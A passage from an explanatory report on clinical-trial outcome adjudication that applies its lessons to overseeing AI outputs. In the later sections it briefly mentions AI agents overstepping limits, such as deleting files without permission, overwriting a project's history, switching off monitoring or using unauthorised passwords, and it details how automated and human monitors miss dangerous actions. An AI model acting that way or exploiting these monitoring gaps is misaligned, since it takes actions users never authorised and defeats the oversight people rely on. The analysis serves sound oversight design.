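That bias is small, but the true one may be larger. Of the 149 reports where both kinds of reviewer had assessed progression, only 92 gave both results. If researchers were more likely to leave one out when the two disagreed, the trials that reported both would show closer agreement than the rest. Funada and colleagues wrote to 121 authors for more details, and only one supplied enough. They also couldn't confirm that the central reviewers were blinded in 42 of the 114 reports they analysed.

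### The PLATO dispute

Both the PLATO trial and its committee were blinded, but people still argue about whether the committee was biased. AstraZeneca sponsored the trial, which compared its anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with clopidogrel in 18,624 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina in 43 countries. Within a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel had a heart attack, a stroke or a death from vascular causes. AstraZeneca's *Clinical Overview* (2009) describes an independent committee, blind to treatment, that judged every endpoint by definitions set in advance.

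Victor Serebruany, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, sued AstraZeneca in 2012 on the US government's behalf under a whistleblower law. He alleged that the committee had added 45 heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and none to the ticagrelor group. Doshi (2024) confirmed those numbers from FDA records in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for The BMJ. The trial's own investigators give different counts in *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*.

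| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Ticagrelor ÷ clopidogrel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA records: sites | 504 | 548 | 0.92 |
| FDA records: after adjudication | 504 | 593 | 0.85 |
| Investigators' paper: sites | 580 | 618 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' paper: committee | 610 | 689 | 0.89 |

The two sets of counts probably cover different events. The investigators explain that 504 and 593 are the heart attacks that counted toward the main endpoint, out of 610 and 689 in all. On their count, the committee added 30 heart attacks for ticagrelor and 71 for clopidogrel. They say it added them because it reviewed suspicious blood tests as well as the events that sites reported. The hazard ratio for heart attack was 0.88 (95% CI 0.78 to 1.00) using the sites' verdicts and 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) using the committee's. Both favour ticagrelor, but only the committee's was statistically significant.

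A careful search for missed heart attacks should find more of them in the group that had more to begin with. But a split of 30 to 71 is much more lopsided than the sites' 580 to 618. How suspicious this is depends on how many individual verdicts the committee changed, which the totals don't show. If it changed only those 101, chance would almost never produce a gap of 41. If it changed 400, adding some heart attacks and rejecting others, the same gap would be only mildly surprising.

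The critics later obtained the verdicts. In *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) found that mismatches between site and committee were nearly even across all 10,704 adjudicated events, including bleeding, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel. Among the 1,878 events in the main endpoint, the committee changed the site's verdict in 211, and 139 of those changes favoured ticagrelor while 72 favoured clopidogrel.

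Serebruany and colleagues put the probability that this happened by chance at about 1 in 485 trillion, which is far too extreme. If each change were a coin toss, a split this uneven would occur roughly once in 200,000 trials. That is still very unlikely, but a coin toss isn't quite the right comparison, since the committee also has more events to add in the group where more occurred. The 1,878 events also appear to be the ones the committee finally counted. If so, the comparison leaves out the events it rejected, and including them could make the imbalance smaller or larger.

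Doshi found a similar pattern in the deaths. The committee's members couldn't resolve major disagreements about the causes of 20 deaths, 17 of them in the clopidogrel group. In six of the 20, the final cause recorded changed whether the death counted towards the main endpoint, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor. Doshi says the disparity raises the possibility of unblinding, but his evidence is the pattern of the verdicts. He doesn't report that any committee member knew which drug a patient was taking. The groups are also small, and people picked them out after the results were known, when lopsided groups are easier to find.

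The US Department of Justice investigated the trial in 2013 and closed the case the next year. A spokesperson told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join the lawsuit. In a reply to The BMJ's *US lawyers investigate trial that secured license for AstraZeneca’s antiplatelet drug* (2013), the trial's executive committee wrote that the decision "should remove any remaining doubts about the reliability of the trial results". That goes too far, because deciding not to join a lawsuit is not the same as reviewing the adjudication committee's verdicts.

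Neither the trial's leaders nor the leaders of its adjudication committee answered Doshi's requests for comment. Claes Held, one of the committee's leaders, later wrote the 2018 account of how large centres prepare files for reviewers. After the article appeared, the trial's co-chairs said it contained no new evidence, according to Sasaki's trade-news report *PLATO Trial Under Renewed Scrutiny 15 Years Later* (2024). Two Swedish researchers also replied to The BMJ, arguing that evidence from natural experiments supports the drug's effectiveness in practice (Uppsala University, *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor*, 2025). Such evidence is relevant to whether the drug works, but it can't show whether the committee was fair.

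Both sides have a stake in the answer. Serebruany brought the lawsuit, and as an FDA reviewer, his co-author Thomas Marciniak had recommended against approval. The executive committee's members received institutional grants from AstraZeneca. The imbalance still needs a better explanation, but it doesn't prove that the blinding failed.

New specialists could reassess the events whose verdicts were changed, including rejected events, without knowing which treatment each patient received. The FDA's three specialists did a similar blinded review of 562 events in PARAGON-HF. The new reviewers would need the original hospital records. Eric Bates, who helped write the US guidelines that recommend ticagrelor and now wants them reviewed, told Medscape that the trial may be too old to be worth adjudicating again.

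### What a reviewer of AI outputs should not see

An overseer checking whether a new AI model is safer than the old one is also comparing two groups. Because harmful outputs are rare, reviewers' errors can hide nearly all of a real improvement, even if the error rates are the same for both models. Suppose 0.2% of the old model's outputs are harmful and 0.1% of the new one's. Reviewers with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 20% will flag about 1.16% of the old model's outputs and 1.08% of the new one's, a drop of only 7% when the true rate fell by half.

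Differential error can do even more damage. Suppose 0.2% of each model's outputs are harmful, but the reviewers trust the new model slightly more, so their false-positive rate for it is 0.9% instead of 1%. They will flag 1.16% of the old model's outputs and 1.06% of the new one's, a larger gap than a real halving of harm produced.

Reviewers making such a comparison therefore shouldn't see which model wrote each output, and the overseer should shuffle the two models' outputs together. Even with the name removed, a reviewer may recognise a model by its layout or the phrases it often uses, much as a reader in the Danish open-label trial could work out a patient's treatment from the medical record. The overseer can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the model after each verdict. If the two models each wrote half of 400 outputs, guessing at random would get about 200 right. If reviewers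 get 300 right, the blinding has failed.

An LLM judge may favour text written by the same model, a bias known as self-preference. Deleting the model's name won't prevent this if the judge responds to the style. A high score for its own model doesn't prove self-preference, since that model's answers may be better. A fairer test is to have blinded experts find 200 harmful outputs from each model and count how many the judge misses. If it misses 20 of the other model's and 40 of its own, its false-negative rates are 10% and 20%. If the two models were equally harmful, the judge's own would look safer, because the judge would catch about 11% fewer of its harmful outputs. An overseer can use a judge from another developer instead, but should run the same test on it, because models with similar training may share the same bias.

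Experts also shouldn't see the first tier's verdict before giving their own. People tend to stay close to the first answer they are given, which psychologists call anchoring. Accepting a machine's answer too readily is usually called automation bias.

Trial committees are often less strict about blinding adjudicators to the site's diagnosis than to the treatment. In POINT, the adjudicators didn't know the treatment, but their files included a summary by the site investigator, and their task was to confirm or refute the site's diagnosis. This may explain some of the 90.7% agreement.

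A little anchoring can make the first tier look much better than it is. Suppose it escalates 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are harmful. Experts with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5% will confirm 305 of them (270 correctly and 35 wrongly). If the experts can see that the first tier called each output harmful, and they accept that label in one case out of five, they will confirm 444. The first tier's apparent precision rises from 31% to 44%, and the number of harmless outputs counted as harmful rises from 35 to 168.

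Anchoring also removes much of the value of a second opinion, because experts influenced by the same first verdict tend to make the same errors.

If experts know that every case in the queue was escalated, they know the first tier's verdict even when it is hidden. To prevent this, the overseer can mix in some outputs that the first tier passed as harmless, without labeling them. Adding 200 of these to the 1,000 escalated outputs would take about 17 more hours of expert time at five minutes each.

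The first tier's reasons are more useful to an expert than its verdict alone, and probably more persuasive. In a log of several hundred actions by an AI agent, a note that the agent deleted a file without permission at step 212 could save an hour of reading. It could also keep the expert from noticing something worse at step 340, or from asking whether the user had permitted the deletion earlier. As a compromise, the expert can record a verdict before reading the reasons, then revise it if necessary. The overseer can keep both verdicts to see how often the reasons changed an expert's mind. If the log is too long to read in full, the first tier can point to several passages without giving its assessment of them.

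### What blinding costs

Blinding can also hide information the reviewer needs. Kahan and colleagues describe trials in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, where a central reader sees only a video of the inside of the colon. The local doctor also knows the patient's symptoms and history, which might bias the reading or improve it. Kahan and colleagues recommend using whichever reviewer makes fewer errors, but it may not be known which one does. Farrant and colleagues raise a similar issue with the POINT trial, where site doctors may have known of symptoms that the adjudicators couldn't see, and the adjudicators had no way to ask them directly.

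An overseer can decide what to hide by asking whether a fact would change the correct verdict under the written criteria. The model's name can be hidden because it doesn't change whether a recommended dose is dangerous. The patient's age, the user's question, the company's instructions to the model, and whether the user had authorised an action might all change the verdict, so an expert who can't see them will have to guess, as the psychiatrists did when each imagined a different person reading the chatbot's answer.

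Some facts that an expert needs to judge an answer also reveal which model wrote it. If only one of the two models runs in a product for hospital doctors, telling the expert that the reader is a doctor reveals the model. The expert still needs to know this, because an answer that suits a doctor may be dangerous for a patient. In such cases it is better to accept this loss of blinding and compare the models on questions that both answered.

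Blinding is also less useful for stopping one dangerous output than for comparing two models. If an expert must decide at short notice whether to block an agent's action, and the same model tried something similar yesterday, the expert should know, because that makes harm more likely. But verdicts made with that knowledge shouldn't be used to compare the two models' safety. For the comparison, the overseer can give a sample of the same cases to other experts who don't know which model was involved.

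## What an expert decision costs and when it is worth buying

Trial organisers must prepare and redact every file and find specialists to read it, but they seldom record what this costs. Farrant and colleagues thought adjudication was probably one of the major expenses of the POINT trial, but made no formal estimate. *Cost-benefit of outcome adjudication in nine randomised stroke trials* (Godolphin, Bath and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest figures, calculated for trials with 25,436 participants in total.

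### Nine stroke trials

Godolphin and colleagues asked the trials' authors how long each review took, what the adjudicators earned and how they handled disagreements. They calculated the cost as the adjudicators' salaries for those hours, plus a payment of £10 per review, £40 per event for four hours of administration, and £650 per trial for a website where adjudicators could see scans and enter verdicts. They measured the benefit as the number of events that adjudication corrected.

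A corrected event cost £2,295 on average. That is the mean of seven trials, because the committees in the other two changed nothing.

| Trial | Events reviewed | Cost per event | Share corrected | Cost per corrected event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROGRESS | 992 | £63 | 9.9% | £635 |
| ESPRIT | 440 | £87 | 11.6% | £753 |
| VITATOPS | 1,260 | £84 | 6.4% | £1,301 |
| J-STARS | 239 | £86 | 4.2% | £2,067 |
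| HAEST | 93 | £69 | 2.2% | £3,204 |
| TARDIS | 1,656 | £82 | 2.1% | £3,989 |
| NASCET | 436 | £255 | 6.2% | £4,116 |
| CABACS | 34 | £80 | 0% | – |
| FASTEST | 24 | £156 | 0% | – |

The mean gives HAEST, which had two corrections, as much weight as PROGRESS, which had 98. Dividing the total cost of all nine trials (about £486,000) by their 303 corrections gives a lower figure, about £1,605.

The cost of a correction is the cost of reviewing an event divided by the share of events that the experts correct. Reviewing an event cost about the same in PROGRESS, a trial of blood pressure drugs, and TARDIS, a trial of anti-clotting drugs, but the PROGRESS committee changed the verdict almost five times as often. If the TARDIS committee had changed verdicts at the same rate, each correction would have cost about £829 instead of £3,989. NASCET, a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries, was expensive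 because two adjudicators each spent two hours on every event.

A low correction rate may mean that the site doctors were accurate, that the cases were easy, or that the adjudicators were anchored on the site's diagnosis. The cost figures can't show which of these explanations applies.

"Corrected" here means only that the committee changed the verdict. *Effects of the end point adjudication process* (Ninomiya, Donnan and colleagues, 2009) reports that the PROGRESS sites recorded 992 strokes and the committee kept 894, so the 98 corrections were strokes that it rejected. If it wrongly rejected ten of them, it fixed 88 errors and made ten new ones, for a net gain of 78 correct verdicts at about £798 each.

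All these costs are approximate, because some of the trials had finished decades earlier and the standard amounts for payments, administration and set-up make up about 60% of the total. The £40 for administration may be low, since the estimate for another trial's coordinating centre was about £55 per event. Godolphin and colleagues also didn't count the time that hospital staff spent assembling files.

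### What ADVANCE got for its money

ADVANCE tested a blood pressure drug and intensive blood sugar control in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. Patients and doctors couldn't tell the drug from a placebo, but the blood sugar treatment was open-label. The main endpoint combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths with damage to the kidneys or eyes. In *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* (2013), Hata, Arima and colleagues compared the results before and after a blinded committee reviewed the events.

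The sites reported at least one such event in 2,443 patients. The committee confirmed 2,077 of these and added 48 patients after searching the trial's records.

| Estimated reduction in risk (95% CI) | Sites' verdicts | Committee's verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure drug | 8% (−1% to 15%) | 9% (0% to 17%) |
| Intensive control of blood sugar | 8% (1% to 15%) | 10% (2% to 18%) |

Hata and colleagues conclude that adjudication had no discernible effect on the main findings. They say its main effect was a slight loss of statistical power, because the committee left fewer events to analyse, which made most of the confidence intervals a little wider. For the main endpoint, though, the estimated benefits also rose and the lower end of each interval moved up by a point, so the evidence for the two treatments was no weaker after adjudication.

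They guess that the process cost more than a million dollars, mostly for collecting extra records, translating documents, paying adjudicators and running a central database. The committee changed whether 414 patients counted as having an event (366 removed and 48 added). At a million dollars, that comes to about $2,400 per change.

### A correct average and a correct case

The committee in ADVANCE changed hundreds of verdicts, but this barely affected the results. The Cochrane review found that committees also made little difference to the results on average across 47 trials. This can happen when, as in POINT, the corrections fall on both groups in similar proportions, because the ratio between the groups then stays almost the same however many verdicts change.

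If the committee instead rejects equal numbers of events in each group, it removes some of the dilution that false positives cause, but the estimated treatment effect can change very little. Suppose the sites report 200 heart attacks on an old drug and 160 on a new one, in groups of equal size, and the committee rejects 27 in each. The ratio of heart attacks on the new drug to those on the old one falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. In PROGRESS, adjudication changed the hazard ratio for stroke from 0.74 to 0.72.

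Corrections can also cancel out within a group. In the open-label stroke trial described in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, a central assessor's disability grade was higher than the committee's for 7.2% of patients and lower for 3.4%. These errors partly offset each other and occurred at similar rates in both treatment groups, so the estimated treatment effect didn't change.

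A trial can tolerate a lot of error of this kind. In their 2022 review, Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations of a blinded 5,000-patient trial, in which sites had to misclassify about 65% of events before the trial missed a real benefit. When the errors favoured one treatment, misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients was enough to change a trial's result. They also mention benefits of adjudication that a comparison of results can't detect, such as site doctors taking more care because they know someone will check.

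A correction can still be valuable when the case itself has consequences. A trial committee's verdict goes into a statistical analysis, usually long after the patient's own doctor has treated the patient. A verdict on an AI output may decide whether someone receives it. Suppose a first tier wrongly releases 50 harmful answers and wrongly blocks 50 harmless ones. It still blocks the right number of answers, so an estimate of how often the model produces harmful ones would be exactly right. If experts corrected all 100 mistakes before release, the estimate wouldn't change, but 50 people would be spared a harmful answer and another 50 would get the help they had asked for.

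An overseer who only wants to know how often a model produces harmful answers needs far fewer expert verdicts than one who wants to stop each harmful answer.

### What experts charge to review AI outputs

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals judge the results. Assessing one piece of AI work took a professional 109 minutes on average and cost $86, while doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. These costs are probably too low, because they are based on the median wage for each occupation and the experts had 14 years of experience on average.

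Shorter outputs take much less time to review. Reviewers in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* spent about ten minutes on each AI-written summary of a patient's records, while an LLM judge took 22 seconds. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test for AI models, doctors earned about 11,000 yen per test case for a planned hour of work, with half an hour for writing the case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers.

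Hourly rates also vary widely. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) values clinicians' time at $100 an hour. They needed about 18 minutes to write the scoring criteria for one case, so each set cost $29.50, compared with two cents for a set written by a language model. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists.

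A ten-minute review at $100 an hour costs about $17, and a 109-minute review at $400 an hour costs about $727. Neither figure includes recruiting and training the experts or gathering the context they need. In PROGRESS, coordination accounted for about £41 of the £63 cost per event. An AI conversation is already digital, so it should cost less to prepare than a hospital file, unless someone has to find out what the user had authorised or what happened afterwards.

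### When to escalate

Expert review is worth buying when it prevents more loss than it costs. If nobody reviews a case, the expected loss is the probability that the first tier is wrong multiplied by the loss that the error would cause. An expert removes only part of that loss, because experts also miss things. The overseer should therefore escalate when:

probability of error × chance the expert corrects it × loss avoided > cost of review

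Suppose a review costs £100, an uncorrected error costs £10,000, and experts correct 80% of the errors in the cases they review. Review is then worth buying when the error rate is above £100 / (0.8 × £10,000), or 1.25%. If 2% of 1,000 cases are wrong, reviewing them all costs £100,000 and corrects 16 of the 20 errors, which saves £160,000. If only 1% are wrong, the same review corrects eight errors and saves £80,000, which is less than it costs.

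With the same chance of correction and a loss of $10,000, the $17 review is worth buying when the probability of error is above about 0.2%, and the $727 review when it is above 9%.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces the rule to earlier work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Under this rule, a review is worth buying if a wrong verdict would do more damage than the cost per corrected event, which is £3,989 at TARDIS prices and £635 at PROGRESS prices.

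An average can still mislead, because the first tier is much more likely to get some cases wrong than others. Suppose it finds 200 of 1,000 outputs doubtful and gets 10% of those wrong, but only 0.5% of the other 800.

| | 200 doubtful outputs | 800 clear outputs | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-tier errors | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Errors corrected | 16 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| Cost of review | £20,000 | £80,000 | £100,000 |
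| Loss avoided | £160,000 | £32,000 | £192,000 |
| Cost per correction | £1,250 | £25,000 | £5,208 |

Reviewing every output costs £5,208 for each £10,000 loss avoided, but nearly all the benefit comes from the doubtful outputs, and reviewing the clear ones loses £48,000. Yu and colleagues show that if there aren't enough experts for every case above the threshold, the overseer should start with the cases where the expected saving is largest.

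Experts can also overturn a correct verdict. If they do this in 1% of the cases that the first tier got right, and each such mistake also costs £10,000, the threshold rises from 1.25% to about 2.5%.

The loss is often the hardest number to estimate, because a few errors may account for most of it. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to grade the failures of GPT-5, a 2025 model, the experts rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. An average loss of £10,000 could come from 97 errors that cost £100 each and three that cost £330,000 each. In that case, the experts' 80% success rate is a poor measure of the review's value unless they also catch 80% of the catastrophic errors.

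The cost of a review and the chance of a correction are also linked, because an expert who reads for longer will usually find more errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this for someone checking AI drafts. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while a missed error creates ten hours of work later. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 5% do, the checker should spend about nine minutes on each draft, and each doubling of the error rate adds about three and a half minutes.

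In this model, underestimating the error rate does more harm than overestimating it. When errors are common, a checker who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes of work per draft, counting the damage from missed errors, compared with seven minutes for one who thinks they are ten times more common. Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When he told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

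A model may not apply the cost rule unprompted. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models by telling them how accurate a prediction was likely to be and letting them act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while the closely related GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. When GPT-5-mini was told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the correct threshold at 75%, it made the lower-cost choice in 76% of cases, up from 65%. That rose to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A smaller model trained to do the calculation step by step was right almost every time, but only about 84% of the time when it wasn't given the accuracy. The calculation is easy to teach, but the model still needs a good estimate of the probability of error.

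The threshold should also depend on what the first tier decided, because its two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Yu and colleagues use the example of a system that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. They suppose that a missed warm day is as bad as paying for 100 expert reviews, and a false alarm as bad as paying for three. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a warning only if its chance is above 33%. If releasing a harmful AI output is also much worse than blocking a harmless one, overseers should set a lower threshold for sending experts the first tier's decisions to release than its decisions to block.

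## Errors the first reviewer never passes on

In the most common design, the experts see only what the first tier flags. Its decisions to release an output never reach them, so an overseer can't set a low threshold for reviewing those decisions. Many trials work this way too, so a heart attack that the site didn't recognise stays out of the results however good the committee is. Kahan and colleagues call this the two-stage approach and think trials should usually avoid it.

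### How the errors of two tiers combine

In a two-stage design, a case counts as an event only if both tiers call it one. The first tier has a false-positive rate φ1 and a false-negative rate θ1, and the experts have rates φ2 and θ2. Assume for now that the errors are independent, meaning the experts are no more likely to get a case wrong when the first tier did.

A non-event slips through only if both tiers make the same mistake, so the two rates multiply:

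combined false-positive rate = φ1 × φ2

A real event has to get past both tiers. The first tier recognises it with probability 1 − θ1 and the experts with probability 1 − θ2. In every other case the event drops out:

combined false-negative rate = 1 − (1 − θ1)(1 − θ2) = θ1 + θ2 − θ1θ2

The last term avoids counting twice the events that both tiers would have missed. The combined rate also equals θ1 + θ2(1 − θ1), so it can't be lower than θ1 or, by the same argument, θ2. Adding experts to a first tier therefore removes false alarms, but it never recovers a missed event and usually misses a few more.

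Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The first tier has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, while both rates are 5% for the experts. The first tier escalates 80 harmful outputs and 990 harmless ones, so the experts read 1,070. They confirm 76 of the 80 and wrongly confirm about 50 of the 990. The two tiers together miss 24 harmful outputs, 20 of which never reached an expert.

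Even perfect experts would find only four more harmful outputs. The experts' results also wouldn't show how many the first tier missed, because their queue would look almost the same if the system had produced 200 harmful outputs and the first tier had missed 120. To find out, someone would have to read some of the 8,930 outputs that the first tier closed.

Correlated errors between the tiers reduce missed harmful outputs but increase false alarms. If the first tier has already missed every harmful output that would fool the experts, the experts will confirm all 80 that reach them, and the combined false-negative rate falls from 24% to 20%. But if every harmless output that would fool the experts also fooled the first tier, all of them reach the experts, and false alarms rise from about 50 to 495.

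More real problems can be lost as tiers are added. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigations. In a system where four layers could each close a case, and each wrongly closed 5% of the real problems it reviewed, about 19% of real problems would never reach a person.

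### Trusting the "no" but not the "yes"

Kahan and colleagues object that the two-stage approach is contradictory. The organisers pay for a committee because they don't trust the sites to say that an event happened, yet they trust the sites to say that one didn't.

They also work out when the approach is at least as good as having experts judge everything. Their standard is how much of a true difference between two groups survives misclassification, which depends on the sum of the two error rates. The first tier must spare the trial at least as many expert false positives as it costs in lost events:

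φ2 × (1 − φ1) ≥ θ1 × (1 − θ2)

If experts have false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, and the first tier has a false-positive rate of 10%, the first tier may miss at most about 4.7% of real events. Kahan and colleagues doubt that organisers would find such a low miss rate at sites whose judgement they already think needs correcting.

This isn't always a contradiction, because a reviewer can be reliable when saying "no" even if their "yes" is often wrong. A doctor who reports every chest pain as a possible heart attack will usually be wrong but will miss very few heart attacks. The objection is strongest when the first tier tries to give the correct answer and sometimes raises false alarms and sometimes misses real cases.

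How much each kind of error matters also depends on how the results are judged. Kahan and colleagues treat the two kinds as equally harmful, which is right for a difference in percentage points. But when events are rare, false positives distort a ratio much more than missed events do. In the earlier example with a true ratio of 0.80 (event rates of 8% and 10%), experts with error rates of 5% who judged every patient would produce a ratio of 0.87, while the two-stage design with first-tier error rates of 20% and 10% would produce 0.81. A trial could therefore miss a quarter of its events and still estimate the ratio quite well. An overseer who wants to stop harmful outputs can't accept missing that many, because each one missed may reach a user.

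To remedy this, Kahan and colleagues suggest that the first tier pass on everything it cannot definitely rule out. In the AI example, suppose this cuts the first tier's false-negative rate to 2% but raises its false-positive rate to 30%.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Experts read everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs the experts read | 1,070 | 3,068 | 10,000 |
| Harmful outputs they confirm | 76 | 93 | 95 |
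| Harmful outputs the first tier closes | 20 | 2 | – |
| Harmful outputs the experts miss | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 149 | 495 |

The lower threshold requires 1,998 more expert readings and finds 17 more harmful outputs, or about 117 readings for each. At five minutes a reading and $100 an hour, each additional harmful output costs just under $1,000 to find. If the experts read everything, they would need another 6,932 readings to find two more. They would also raise 346 more false alarms, because they would misjudge one in twenty of the harmless outputs that the first tier had been screening out.

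The remedy works only if the first tier has some doubt about the cases it gets wrong. If 10 of the 20 missed outputs look completely harmless to it, no threshold will send them to an expert unless it sends everything.

The experts also have to stay accurate as the queue gets longer and the share of real problems in it falls, in this example from 7.5% to 3.2%. If boredom raised their false-negative rate from 5% to about 22%, they would find only as many harmful outputs as they did with the shorter queue.

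Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user to approve each command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command and showed it to 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't specialists and weren't working on their own projects, so experts would probably do better, but they might tire in the same way.

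### A two-stage reviewer in use

Auto mode replaces most of those requests with an automated reviewer, and its published error rates show the two-stage trade-off in a working system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a language model first gives a quick yes or no on each action and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

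| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the real dangerous actions the first stage flagged. It now accounts for more of the misses than the first stage does, as the experts do in the lower-threshold example. The two stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The formula for false negatives still works if θ2 is the second stage's error rate on the cases that reach it.

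The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Claude Code can read and search files, and edit them inside the project folder, without going through either stage of review. Anthropic exempts these actions by type, so the exemption doesn't depend on the model's judgement of each case. Its reasons are that reading changes nothing and that developers can inspect and undo edits to a project.

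A list like this can easily become too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rules allowing either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Auto mode ignores those rules because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the reviewer.

### What trial sites leave out

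The first tier's 20% false-negative rate in the example is close to what researchers have found at trial sites. GLOBAL LEADERS, an open-label trial of the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor in 15,991 patients who had received coronary stents, relied almost entirely on the sites' own reports. In a substudy called GLASSY, researchers searched for unreported events in the trial records of 7,585 patients from the 20 sites with the highest enrollment, then gave both the reported and unreported events to a blinded committee.

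The committee confirmed 2,103 events, and the sites had not reported 377 of them (18%) (Leonardi, 2021, *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY*).

| | Confirmed events | Not reported by the site | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeding | 1,563 | 260 | 17% |
| Heart attack | 288 | 56 | 19% |
| Stroke | 95 | 19 | 20% |
| Clot in a stent | 157 | 42 | 27% |

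The sites and the committee used the same definitions, and the sites' staff had received training in them. The committee confirmed 87% of the unreported events it reviewed and 88% of the reported ones, so the unreported events weren't especially doubtful. But a cardiologist had already discarded the unreported events that clearly couldn't qualify, so the raw search must have been less accurate than the 87% suggests.

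The true share of missed events may be higher than 18%. The researchers could search only the forms that sites had filled in, so they could not find events that nobody had written down. Smaller sites may also report less reliably than the 20 in the substudy.

Hata and colleagues found far less in the ADVANCE diabetes trial, where a similar search added 48 patients and raised the confirmed total by only about 2%. We can't tell from the count alone whether the sites missed very little or the search was worse at finding what they missed.

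### Signs that force a referral

Organisers can use triggers, which are objective signs that send a case to the experts whatever the first reviewer thinks. *Rationale and design of a prospective substudy of clinical endpoint adjudication processes* (Leonardi, Franzone and colleagues, 2019) describes two levels of trigger planned for GLASSY. A term closely linked to a heart attack, such as "unstable angina", would send the case straight to the committee. A term with a looser link, such as "hypertensive crisis", would send it to a separate doctor, who would forward it only if a heart attack seemed possible.

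The trials in *Cardiovascular safety with linagliptin in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus* used a list of terms fixed in advance and also sent every death to the committee.

The PURSUIT trial compared eptifibatide, another anti-clotting drug, with a placebo in 10,948 patients who had unstable angina or a certain kind of heart attack, and looked for new heart attacks over the next 30 days. *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial* (Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, 2001) describes how a computer picked out patients whose sites had reported a heart attack, as well as those with raised heart enzymes in the blood, a suspicious ECG, further episodes of poor blood flow to the heart or an urgent procedure to restore it.

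A search that went beyond the sites' own reports sent 5,005 patients' files to the committee, nearly half of the trial. The committee found heart attacks in 1,415 of these patients, including 816 whose heart attacks the sites had missed. If it had reviewed only the 766 patients whose heart attacks the sites had reported, it would have confirmed 599. The committee therefore had to review about five extra files for each additional heart attack it found.

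The committee's wider count also made the drug look less effective. Based on the sites' verdicts, eptifibatide reduced deaths and heart attacks by 19%, from 10.0% of patients to 8.1%. Based on the committee's, it reduced them by 9.6%, from 15.7% to 14.2%. For heart attacks alone, the committee added slightly more patients in the eptifibatide group than in the placebo group. Many of the added cases may have been small enzyme rises after a heart procedure. The trial's definition could count these as heart attacks, but Mahaffey and colleagues note that doctors often don't. The drug may not prevent such rises, or some may not have been heart attacks in any useful sense. A trigger finds cases that meet the written definition, so a poor definition will produce more of the wrong cases.

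PURSUIT's triggers worked partly because the trial collected enzyme results from all but 26 patients, whether or not a doctor suspected a heart attack. If doctors order a test only when they suspect a problem, a trigger based on that test can't catch the cases they don't suspect.

The first reviewer also shouldn't be able to veto a trigger. In the PLATO trial, the committee reviewed every patient who had heart surgery, whatever the site investigator thought. But Serebruany and colleagues write that when committee members noticed an unreported event, the trial registered it for adjudication only if the site investigator agreed.

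### Triggers for AI outputs

For AI agents, the best triggers are probably records of actions such as deleting a database, spending money, switching off monitoring or using a password nobody had given the agent. Simple software can check for these without deciding whether the agent had a good reason. For medical answers, a trigger might be a dose above the published maximum or a user's later report of being harmed.

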